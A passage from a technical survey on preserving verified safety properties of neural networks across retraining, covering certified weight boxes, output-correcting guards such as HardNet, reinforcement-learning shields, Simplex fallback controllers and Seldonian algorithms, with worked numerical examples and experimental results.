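The last-layer formula in the previous section gave one safe weight region, a circle of radius 0.179 around the old weights. The box a ≤ 1.3, b ≥ 0.6 is also safe. Its worst corner is a = 1.3, b = 0.6, where the output at x = 1 is exactly 1.0. The property holds after retraining on any data with any procedure, as long as the final weights lie in the box.

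Projection keeps the weights in the safe region by replacing the proposed weights with the nearest point of the region. For a box, this means setting any weight beyond its limit to that limit. Ordinary retraining proposed a = 1.6 and b = 0.8. Projection reduces a to 1.3 and leaves b unchanged, and the largest output is then 0.9. However, the new task needs 1.6x at low readings, and the projected network gives 1.3x, which is 19% too low. The original network gave 1.2x, so the operator gets only a quarter of the intended improvement.

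The point a = 1.6, b = 1.2 does the new task perfectly and is safe, but it lies outside the box. No safe box can contain both that point and the current weights (1.2, 0.8), because any box that does also contains (1.6, 0.8), which violates the property.

The exact region has a slanted edge, b = 2a − 2, which greatly affects training. Suppose the operator projects onto the exact region after every training step. Once a passes 1.4, each step pushes the weights slightly over the edge, and projection moves them back to the nearest point on it, which raises b a little. The weights slide along the edge until they reach (1.6, 1.2). The change in b comes from the shape of the region, not from the training data. With two weights, the exact region can be worked out by hand. With thousands of weights and several layers, this is infeasible, so practical methods use boxes even though boxes leave out some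 safe weights.

### Searching for the largest box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turned this into a general method. They call a safe weight region a locally invariant domain and define it as a connected set T that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures how badly the network with weights θ′ does on an input x with correct label y, E is the average over the old task's distribution, and δ is the highest average the operator will accept. In the experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy.

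The condition does not depend on future training data, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker picks the data. It also does not require good performance on the new task. A set containing only the current weights satisfies the definition but prevents all learning, so researchers look for the largest region they can find.

The search is restricted to boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The framework also allows zonotopes, which can have slanted sides. To test a box, they run a sample from the old task through the network with every weight replaced by its range, which gives a range for the score of each label. This is the interval arithmetic of the first section, applied to weights instead of inputs. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, then every network in the box classifies that sample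 correctly. The test takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

The search maximises

L = size(T) + λ·(δ − average bound on φ over the samples)

where λ ≥ 0 acts as a price on breaking the limit. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It raises λ if the bound exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise, and then it moves the sides of the box in the direction that increases L. Optimisation theory calls the box the primal variable and the price the dual variable, hence the name primal-dual. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no slope to follow, so it uses the probability assigned to the correct label as a substitute. A final check with the true accuracy then decides what the box certifies.

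In the example, the box extends up from a = 1.2 by p and down from b = 0.8 by q. The output at the worst corner is 0.8 + p + 0.5q, so p + 0.5q can be at most 0.2. The area p·q is largest at p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, which gives the box a ≤ 1.3, b ≥ 0.6.

That box is the largest by this measure but not the most useful, because it uses half of the safety margin to let b fall, which the new task doesn't require. A box with p = 0.2 and q = 0 has no area but would let a rise to 1.4.

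Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that best suited the next task had appeared early. They suspect that the search widens the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output while leaving the weights that matter most almost fixed. So they stop the search early and save several boxes as it runs. When training on the next task, they project the weights onto either the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

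They also tried using a small sample of data from the next task to guide the search. In a test on handwritten digits, they used the sample to find the weights that mattered least for that task and froze 82.5% of all weights. Accuracy on the second task rose from 20% with an ordinary box to 73%. The best result without data from the next task was 39%. These are averages over 15 runs that varied a lot, with standard deviations of around 15 to 25 points, but the size of the gain suggests that choosing the right directions matters more than the volume of the region. An operator who knows roughly what the next update is for should use that knowledge when computing the region.

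### Whether the samples that chose the region can certify it

The search sees only a finite sample of the old task, so the guarantee needs a margin for sampling error. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take it from Hoeffding's inequality for independent samples. For accuracy, the operator subtracts

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

from the measured value, where N is the number of samples and β is the accepted probability of being wrong. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 3.9 percentage points. A box whose worst-case accuracy on the sample is 90% then supports a claim of 86.1%. With 10,000 samples the correction falls to 1.2 points.

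One correction is enough for any number of later updates. Each sample scores 1 if every network in the box classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise. Every network in the box has a true accuracy at least as high as the true average of these scores, so a lower bound on that average is also a lower bound on the accuracy of each network, including those nobody has trained yet.

But the inequality requires the box to be fixed before anyone looks at the samples. If the search used the same samples to decide how far each side could go, it will have stretched the box in directions that happen to be harmless for those samples but may be harmful for others. Training the network on the same samples makes the problem worse. A network that has memorised 1,000 images gets all of them right, so subtracting 3.9 points from 100% gives 96.1%, even though the network may do no better than chance on new images.

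Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for samples held out from training, but their pseudocode uses each task's training set to train the network and then to search for the box. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the certified accuracies hold for the training samples, but the correction does not extend them to new data.

If there is enough data, the remedy is to train and choose the box with one part and certify it with another. Saving several boxes makes the correction slightly larger, because the claim must then hold for all of them at once. The digit experiments ran 200 iterations and saved a box every 20, which gives ten boxes. β must therefore be divided by ten, which raises the correction for 1,000 samples from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

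The training data itself may be able to tell us more. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from a set of weights that contains every model the training procedure could have returned if up to k training examples had been different. If the loss on an example varies little across this set, then changing k training examples has little effect on that loss, and performance on the training data is a better guide to performance on new data. But this measures how sensitive training is to its data, and would need further work before it could certify a box fitted afterwards to the same samples.

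### What the experiments trained and certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two kinds of text classification. They show most of the certified and achieved accuracies in charts and describe them in words.

**Split-MNIST** divides the handwritten digits into five tasks, each with one odd and one even digit. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the box covered all three. In the easiest version, the network is told which pair the digit belongs to, and every method compared preserved performance on earlier tasks. In the harder versions, the network isn't told the task and must either classify the digit as odd or even or identify it among all the digits seen so far. Average accuracy in these versions fell with every method as tasks were added. The boxes did about as well as methods without guarantees and preserved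 performance on the first task better in the odd-or-even version.

**Split-CIFAR10** does the same with small colour photographs. The researchers trained a whole ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on the first task, and after that changed only the classifier at the end. The main text describes this classifier as the final linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a small network of several layers. When the task was to tell animals from other objects, the boxes gave better accuracy than the alternatives throughout, although their certified accuracy was lower than the actual accuracy of the uncertified methods.

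**Hate speech.** The text experiments used language models from OpenAI, Voyage and others to turn each message into a list of numbers, and trained only a single linear layer on top. The researchers first trained this layer on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and computed a box of weights that preserved its balanced accuracy there (the average of the accuracies on hateful and other messages). They then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. Keeping the weights inside the box sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset. Some combinations matched or beat the baseline, but the baseline used one particular language model throughout, so a better language model could explain part of that.

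**Sentiment in several languages.** The same procedure updated a classifier of English reviews on other languages, using an eight-language dataset. With three of the language models, the results were close to, and occasionally better than, those of elastic weight consolidation, a popular method that penalises changes to important weights. Certified accuracy on the original task stayed well above a trivial level.

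All of these certificates concern average accuracy on a distribution. A hate-speech classifier with a certified accuracy of 80% could still misclassify one message in five, and each update could change which ones. None of the experiments includes a proof that some output never occurs for any input in a range. The projection step doesn't depend on averages, and the box for the example network protects a property of every input. But proving such a property requires bounds over all inputs and all weights in the box at once, which are looser than bounds for one input at a time.

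Getting the guarantee also takes extra time. For two tasks involving digits, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, including 13 for the search, while ordinary training took 16.

### Why early layers freeze

The larger systems changed only their last layers because interval bounds get looser with every layer that a change passes through.

Suppose an early unit multiplies an input of 1 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. A hundred units in the next layer copy the result, and the output adds fifty of the copies and subtracts the other fifty, so it is zero whatever the weight is. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they could vary independently. It therefore allows one group of fifty to be 1.1 while the other is 0.9, which gives an output range of −10 to 10. The simple bound of 1.2 in the first section was loose for the same reason, since it used two different values of x in one formula.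 In a deep network this happens again at each layer.

A weight in the last layer doesn't have this problem. For a given sample, it appears once in the score of one label, so the range of that score is exact.

A small range on an early weight uses up much of the safety margin, so a search for the largest box gives early layers narrow ranges and leaves the margin for later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of sufficiently deep networks to be effectively frozen. They say their method applies in principle to models of any size, and suggest that a developer could use it to let customers fine-tune a language model without losing its safety behaviour, but their experiments are far from demonstrating this. A box that freezes every layer except the last still gives a valid guarantee, but it rules out most of what people mean by fine-tuning. The methods that do constrain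 a language model's inner weights come without a proof.

### Boxes inside boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method, InterContiNet, which computes a region of weights during training. The region is a box, described by a centre and a radius for each weight. For every new task, the method first trains the centres in the ordinary way but keeps them inside the previous task's box. It then fixes the centres, makes each radius as large as the previous box allows, and shrinks the radii until the worst network in the new box is accurate enough. Each box lies inside the one before it, so the final weights satisfy the accuracy guarantees of all earlier tasks.

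The operator chooses what fraction of the network's accuracy to protect. In one run, the network reached 95.3% on its first task, and a threshold of 95% guaranteed at least 0.95 × 95.3%, or 90.5%, from then on. A higher threshold gives smaller boxes, which leave less room for later tasks. Actual accuracy can be far above the guarantee. Even with a threshold of 5%, first-task accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, although the guarantee was too weak to prevent further training from ruining it.

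On the version of Split-MNIST where the network must name any digit seen so far, InterContiNet averaged 40.7% accuracy at the end of training. Elastic weight consolidation reached 18.9%, and Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, reached 49.4%. Training on all the digits together gives 98.5%. On photographs, when the network was told which task it faced, InterContiNet reached 72.6% and Learning without Forgetting 93.0%. So the guarantee did not make InterContiNet worse than other methods that restrict weights, but restricting weights gave lower accuracy than restricting outputs. This fits the example network, where many different weights give the same safe outputs and a box excludes most of them.

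Wołczyk and colleagues compute their guarantees on the training set, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold if the test data differ. They also had to avoid batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can predict how those averages will change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat InterContiNet as a forerunner with two weaknesses. It starts with large boxes and shrinks them until they pass, so it accepts the first valid box instead of looking for the largest. The shrinking is also unstable: boxes tend to collapse, and the original experiments needed learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Their own method avoids nesting by computing a separate box for each task and requiring the weights to stay in all of them. The overlap always contains the current weights, but it may shrink to little more than those weights after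 many tasks.

Computing a fresh box around the new weights can give them more room to change. In the example, a fresh box around (1.3, 0.8) would allow a to reach 1.35, and the next one 1.375. Further boxes would bring a closer to 1.4 but never past it, because the training data never move b. For a property such as y ≤ 1, the operator can repeat the proof at any time because it needs only the input range, but a proof about average accuracy needs samples kept from the old task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed fresh boxes using stored samples. With 15,000 samples, their method outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also uses old data, in the hardest version of Split-MNIST.

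### Certificates that guide retraining

Pham and Sun's method, Certified Continual Learning, protects properties that hold for every input in a range, without fixing a region of weights in advance. It attaches certificates to the network and uses them throughout retraining. A certificate gives ranges for each layer, and the ranges for one layer must imply those for the next, so anyone can check the certificate one layer at a time.

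Retraining has four parts.

1. The method draws a few inputs from the range that each certificate covers, labels them with the old network, and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, a penalty applies whenever an input covered by a certificate pushes a unit outside its certified range. If the network has gained new units, a second penalty discourages changes to the old weights.
3. After each round of training, the method checks every certificate. If one has failed, it tries to verify the property again from scratch.
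4. If that fails too, it adjusts individual units to bring them back within their ranges, widening the ranges first where the property allows it.

If a certificate still cannot be restored, the method drops it. Pham and Sun prove that all certificates remaining at the end are valid. They do not guarantee that every certificate will remain, though all of them did in their experiments. The table shows how many properties survived one round of retraining, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

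| Networks | Ordinary retraining | Ordinary, with 20% of old data | Certified | Certified, with 20% of old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 42 properties | 37 (89.3%) | 42 (90.8%) | 42 (89.4%) | 42 (90.7%) |
| Digits, 25 properties | 0 (46.9%) | 23 (93.0%) | 25 (74.7%) | 25 (93.2%) |
| Photographs, 25 properties | 0 (37.0%) | 4 (46.8%) | 25 (33.0%) | 25 (39.8%) |
| Census, 10 properties | 10 (81.9%) | 10 (84.1%) | 10 (82.6%) | 10 (84.1%) |

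The first part, adding the extra inputs to ordinary retraining, preserved all the properties except one on a single ACAS Xu network, even without penalties or adjustments. For the digits and photographs, this took ten inputs per certificate. These inputs helped more than a fifth of the original training data did, since that data rarely falls within the ranges that the certificates cover. Only one network needed the fourth part, an adjustment that lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

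The example network shows why so few inputs can be enough. If the single input x = 1 is added to the new training data, with the old network's output of 0.8 as its target, only a = 1.6 and b = 1.6 fit all the data perfectly. The output is then 1.6x up to x = 0.5 and 0.8 beyond it, so the network does the new task and keeps the property. These weights lie far outside the box, so projection would have ruled them out. The extra input led training to them but doesn't prove anything, so the operator still needs the recheck. The old and new targets didn't conflict at x = 1, which helped. An extra input at x = 0.25 would have had a target of 0.3, whereas the new task requires 0.4. Pham and Sun warn that too many extra inputs can distort what the network learns, and use no more than ten per certificate.

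Preserving the certificates can still reduce accuracy. With 20% of the old data available, the photograph classifier reached 46.8% accuracy under ordinary retraining and 39.8% when the certificates were preserved, although the ordinary version kept only four of its 25 properties.

The networks were small, with between 139 and 4,582 neurons by Pham and Sun's count, which includes the inputs. The digit classifier had 75 hidden units before retraining and 150 afterwards, and the largest photograph classifier had 1,500. The extra inputs and penalties would work at any size, and they added only about half a minute to the seven and a half minutes that the photograph classifier took to retrain. Verification limits how large the networks can be, as it does for every method that ends with a recheck.

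Pham and Sun also retrained a digit classifier four times, adding two digits each time, with certificates only for 25 images of the digits 0 and 1. All 25 certificates were still valid at the end. The classifier then recognised 64% of zeros, 78% of ones, none of the digits from 2 to 7, and over 95% of the eights and nines it had just learned.

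## Enforcing the property outside the part that is trained

Pham and Sun's certificates constrain every layer of a network, but a property such as y ≤ 1 concerns only the output. An operator can enforce it there with a guard, a fixed component outside the trained part, and leave the weights unconstrained.

For the example network, the guard outputs the smaller of y and 1. After retraining to a = 1.6 and b = 0.8, the guard changes every output for x above 0.75 to 1. At low readings the network's output is 1.6x, which is at most 0.8, so the guard leaves it unchanged and the system does the new task exactly. The system also keeps the property, and nobody has to verify the new weights, compute a box or store old data.

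The guard doesn't restore the old behaviour. Before retraining, readings of 0.8 and 1.0 produced commands of 0.72 and 0.8, and now both produce 1. The guard had nothing to correct before retraining, but now it acts on a quarter of the input range. Counting how often it acts is therefore an easy way to notice that retraining has changed more than the operator intended.

### Correcting the output

Suppose a system has several outputs, written as a vector y, and the property is a linear constraint c·y ≤ d. Here c is a vector, d is a number, and c·y means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The guard replaces y with

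y′ = y − c·max(0, c·y − d)/‖c‖²

where ‖c‖² is c·c. If y already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and y stays as it is. Otherwise, the guard moves y by the shortest route to the boundary of the allowed region. Multiplying both sides by c gives

c·y′ = c·y − max(0, c·y − d) = min(c·y, d) ≤ d

This calculation doesn't use the weights, so the result holds for any network, before, during and after retraining. With c = 1 and d = 1, the formula is the guard for the example network.

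The constraint can also change with the input x. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example in which the first of two outputs must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, a network output of (3, 5) breaks this constraint, and the formula moves it to (4, 4).

HardNet extends the formula to several constraints. It requires that, for every input, some output satisfies all of them, and that no constraint is a combination of the others. The second condition means there can be no more constraints than output dimensions, although each constraint can have both a lower and an upper limit.

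Min and Azizan also prove that the correction doesn't reduce what a network can learn, apart from ruling out functions that break the constraints. With one constraint, this is because moving a forbidden output to the nearest allowed point can only bring it closer to a target in the allowed region. The boxes in the previous section have no such guarantee.

In one test, the researchers trained networks on 50 points of a function between −1.2 and 1.2, then evaluated them between −2 and 2. HardNet satisfied the constraints from the start of training, including where it had no data, and its mean squared error was 0.16. An ordinary network had an error of 1.85. Adding a penalty for violations at the training points raised the error to 2.36, and that network still broke the constraints by as much as 3.7.

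### The price of the correction for a robot

Min and Azizan then trained a controller to steer a simulated wheeled robot around two obstacles. Avoiding an obstacle isn't itself a linear constraint on the robot's next command, so they used a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or more only in safe states. The command must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

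with α a positive constant. Far from an obstacle h is large, and the robot may approach quickly. Close to it, h is near zero and the robot may hardly approach at all. For this robot, the rate of change depends linearly on the command, so the correction formula applies.

| Controller | Cost | Largest accumulated violation | Computing time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 0.23 ms |
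| Network with a penalty | 480.10 | 6.92 | 0.22 ms |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0 | 2.71 ms |
| Hand-designed controller with a safety filter | 948.32 | 0 | 579.29 ms |

The cost combines the robot's distance from its goal with the effort of steering, but doesn't include violations, so HardNet's cost was 23% higher than the ordinary network's. The network trained with a penalty came within 8% of HardNet's cost. It seemed to avoid the obstacles in the trajectories that Min and Azizan plotted, but it broke the barrier condition, which is stricter than not colliding. The last row shows a filter that changes each command of a hand-designed controller as little as possible. It is just as safe as HardNet, but it isn't trained to plan a good route around the obstacles.

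*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit on the number of constraints. Its output layer tries combinations of constraints, computes a corrected output for each, discards outputs that break another constraint, and uses the nearest one left. With m constraints there are up to 2^m − 1 combinations, though a reduced version of the method tries fewer.

The robot had to avoid three obstacles and stay within limits on its position, speed and turning rate, but it had only two outputs. HardNet's assumptions no longer held, and it broke 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles. CAffNet broke none, but its cost was 8.62 × 10⁵, compared with 4.51 × 10⁵ for HardNet. Some of the difference arose because CAffNet went around obstacles that HardNet drove into.

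Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the correction only after training an ordinary network. The robot broke no rule, but it got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Someone who retrains a controller with such a correction should therefore keep the correction in place during retraining, so that the network learns how it will change the network's outputs.

Many requirements are not linear. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex constraints, whose allowed region has no dents or holes, by repeating a correction until the output settles. *HardNet++* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear constraints, for which a single formula may not exist. With repeated corrections, the guarantee also depends on whether the output is close enough to the allowed region when the computation stops.

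### Shields for sequences of actions

Correcting the current output is too late if the trouble started several steps earlier. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers address this problem with a shield. The shield blocks or replaces any action that might leave the agent unable to stay safe.

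*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

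They write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. One formula is "always (level < 100)". They then build the shield in three steps.

1. They translate the requirements and a rough model of the tank into two finite-state automata, and combine these into a game with 602 states. The environment chooses how the water level changes, and the agent chooses the valve position.
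2. An algorithm finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with every state that breaks no requirement, then repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the agent out of the remaining set.
3. In each state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the final set.

The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, or from 94 to 100. The shield also prevents the agent from closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could use up 3 litres.

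A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. In the second design, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them, so the shield must stay on after training. The shield depends only on the requirements and the model of the tank, so the operator can retrain or replace the agent without rebuilding the shield.

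When the environment is partly random, every action may carry some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky action if none qualifies. The threshold applies to each action separately, so risk can accumulate over a run. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 1% risk, and returns to a perfectly safe state whenever no violation occurs. The chance of at least one violation is then about 63%.

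### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground next to lava. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava, and on slippery tiles it had a 10% chance of sliding sideways. They tested agents without a shield and with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, averaging five runs of each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

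Alshiekh and colleagues found much the same in four settings, including a simulated car that had to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In an underwater Atari game, shielding left the score unchanged. They report that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four settings, although the details of the shield mattered. In one grid world, the agent found the best path only when it gave the shield three ranked actions to choose from and was not penalized for actions the shield replaced.

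Shields can make an agent worse at its task, but the total rewards in the lava, car and grid-world experiments don't show by how much. Those rewards included a penalty for violations, so a shielded agent gained by avoiding penalties and may have lost by being unable to take a shortcut, and the total combines both effects. The robot experiment with HardNet left violations out of its performance measure, and there enforcing safety visibly worsened performance.

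### A fallback controller and a switching rule

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when necessary instead of correcting individual outputs. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler, verified fallback controller, and a rule for switching between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, bases its run-time protection on Simplex because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

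Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a braking rule for trains that works in this way. The train is at position x with speed v and must not pass point e. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and up to T seconds pass before the next decision. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. A proof assistant can verify that a train following this rule never passes e.

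The same rule can protect a rover driving towards an obstacle. Suppose the rover is moving at 2 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and decides which to do every half second. If it accelerates for half a second, it travels 1.125 metres and reaches 2.5 metres per second. It then needs another 3.125 metres to stop. The learned controller may therefore accelerate only if at least 4.25 metres are clear ahead, and the fallback brakes if there is less.

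If the operator retrains or replaces the learned controller, the proof still applies, because it contains A, B, T and the distances but no weights. The operator must confirm that those numbers are still right. Suppose the new network is larger and slower, and the switching rule has to wait for it, so decisions come every 0.8 seconds. The rover then needs 5.84 metres, and a rule that still allows acceleration at 4.25 metres would let it hit the obstacle. A new controller that can demand stronger acceleration would cause a similar problem. Changing the fallback or the switching rule requires a new proof. After any of these changes, the operator must also retest whether the rover reaches its destinations, which the proof doesn't cover.

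In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, instead retrained the neural controller while the system ran and then returned control to it. They tested this on a rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports timings for a similar scheme. Over nine test settings, the fallback was in control for 40 to 128 time steps. Retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after it became safe to return control, less than a tenth of the time between two commands.

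The fallback can be hard to verify too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They prove that this arrangement is safe even though it uses no information about the internals of either controller. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. With this design, an operator could replace either controller without a new proof, as long as the checks and the model behind them stay valid.

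### Guards that learn too

A fixed guard needs a model that someone wrote in advance, so cautious assumptions in the model make the system cautious too. If the rover's maker can promise only 0.5 metres per second squared of braking, the rover needs 7.375 metres of clear space ahead before it may accelerate, even if its brakes are twice as strong.

Feng and colleagues let the system measure such quantities while it runs. An expert first gives a single proof of the rule that covers every possible value of the braking bound, and the system then tightens the bound as it takes measurements. The method requires that a tighter bound can only make the rule more permissive, so a state that counted as safe never becomes unsafe after an update. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with a stated probability.

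In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) deal with unknown probabilities in the environment. Their method uses samples to estimate a range for each probability, so that with high confidence all the ranges contain the true values. The shield then uses the worst values in those ranges. It also limits the total probability of a violation and counts each risky action against that limit, which prevents small risks from adding up over a run as they did above. More samples narrow the ranges and let the agent do more. In their experiments, an existing kind of shield that used single best estimates instead of ranges could violate the safety requirement.

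An updated guard, like an updated network, may no longer be safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) leaves the choice of learning algorithm open and accepts a new set of safe states only after it passes a certification test. The method uses separate data to build the set and to test it, a precaution missing from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' pseudocode. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continuously re-estimates the shield from the agent's experience. However, the agent may have to try actions that the current shield forbids in order to learn whether they are safe.

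Some recent methods also learn the fallback. *ProSh* (2025) gives a safety guarantee at every step of training, with an allowance of

γΔ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the error in the learned estimate of future violations and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later violations count. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 becomes an allowance of 0.099. The allowance shrinks to zero only as the estimate becomes exact. *RECREG* (2026) trains the task policy and the backup policy together, and its shield can wrongly permit unsafe actions early in training. By contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relies on a backup controller with a certified safe region, and lets the learned policy act only where the backup can bring the system back to that region within a set number of steps. This seems the better choice where violations during training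 are unacceptable. If the fallback also changes with every update, the operator again has a trained component whose guarantee can lapse.

### Where guards stop working

**The guard has to measure the quantities the property refers to.** This is easy when the property is a limit on the output. In the Atari game, Alshiekh and colleagues' agent received only images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real vehicle can't get such values from a simulator. If it uses a trained network to estimate the distance to an obstacle from camera images, that network is part of the guard, and retraining it can break the property.

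**The model has to be right.** If water could enter the tank at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the shield would still permit it. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't show that the constraints are complete or the model is accurate. A correct model can also become wrong after a move to new surroundings. Models are hard to build, too. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

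**The fallback has to keep the system both safe and useful.** Braking protects the rover because a stationary rover is safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep flying and avoiding traffic, which is much harder to verify. Even a safe fallback can make the system worthless if it takes over too often.

**A guard enforces only the stated property.** ACAS Xu's property 3 forbids the advisory "no conflict" for a certain range of inputs. For inputs in that range, a guard could replace "no conflict" with the network's second choice. The property would then survive any retraining, including in the five networks where Pham and Sun found that it was lost, but the second choice might be a turn in the wrong direction. A guard could even preserve robustness around their 25 test images by storing the 25 correct labels. That would defeat the purpose, because people prove robustness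 of the network around a few images to get some evidence of how it treats others, which a guard doesn't provide.

Many properties that people want from a trained system have no formula. Nobody can write down a vector c and a number d such that c·y ≤ d exactly when a text is honest, or list the states in which a conversation has become harmful. A developer can train a second model to check the first one's answers, such as the safety filters used around language models. But the second model also makes mistakes, so testing can at best support a statistical guarantee for it, and only for texts like those in the test.

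## Guarantees about the training procedure instead of the trained result

Verification requires a network small enough to check, and a guard requires a formula for the property. An operator without a small enough network or a formula can still test each retrained version and release it only if it passes. If the test is a fixed part of the training procedure, the operator can prove that the procedure rarely releases weights that lack the property, instead of proving that a particular set of weights has it. That guarantee still holds after retraining, because each retraining is another run of the same procedure.

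Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the training procedure, and a(D) is the set of weights it returns. The user chooses a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. δ is the largest acceptable probability of returning unacceptable weights. Only the data are random, and a particular network is either acceptable or not, so the probability describes the procedure. For example, a procedure might return acceptable networks for 95% of the datasets it could receive.

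For the example network, g could be the share of sensor readings for which y exceeds 1, minus 1%. With δ = 5%, the released network may break the limit on up to 1% of readings, and there is a 5% chance that the procedure releases one that breaks it more often.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call a procedure that meets this requirement a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An earlier version of their work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), describes the steps for fitting a line to data.

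1. The algorithm splits the data, keeping 20% to choose a candidate and 80% for a safety test.
2. On the first part, it looks for the most accurate candidate that it expects to pass the test. It deliberately overestimates how strict the test will be, because a candidate that seems only just good enough would often fail.
3. On the second part, it computes an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the operator keeps the old system.

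Only the third step provides the guarantee. The second step could use any training method, even one that ignores safety, and at worst the procedure would fail to find a solution more often.

However, the algorithm must not use the test data to choose the candidate. If it tried 1,000 unacceptable networks on that data, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 would pass, and the algorithm could return any of them. The Hoeffding correction for safe weight regions needed separate data for the same reason.

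A procedure that always returns "no solution found" meets the requirement but is useless, so it matters how much data a procedure needs before it returns a solution. Thomas and colleagues measured this in 2,000 trials on artificial data, with δ = 5%. The version that used Hoeffding's inequality never returned an unacceptable line, but it needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution in most trials. A version that used Student's t-test needed about 1,500 and still kept its failure rate under 5%. The t-test assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve, so its guarantee is only approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with this kind of approximate guarantee quasi-Seldonian.

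### Insulin doses and student grades

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues adjusted the insulin doses of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. They counted a change as unacceptable if it made low blood sugar more common than under the initial treatment. A standard learning algorithm often made such changes, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm made no unacceptable changes in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment after one to five months of data.

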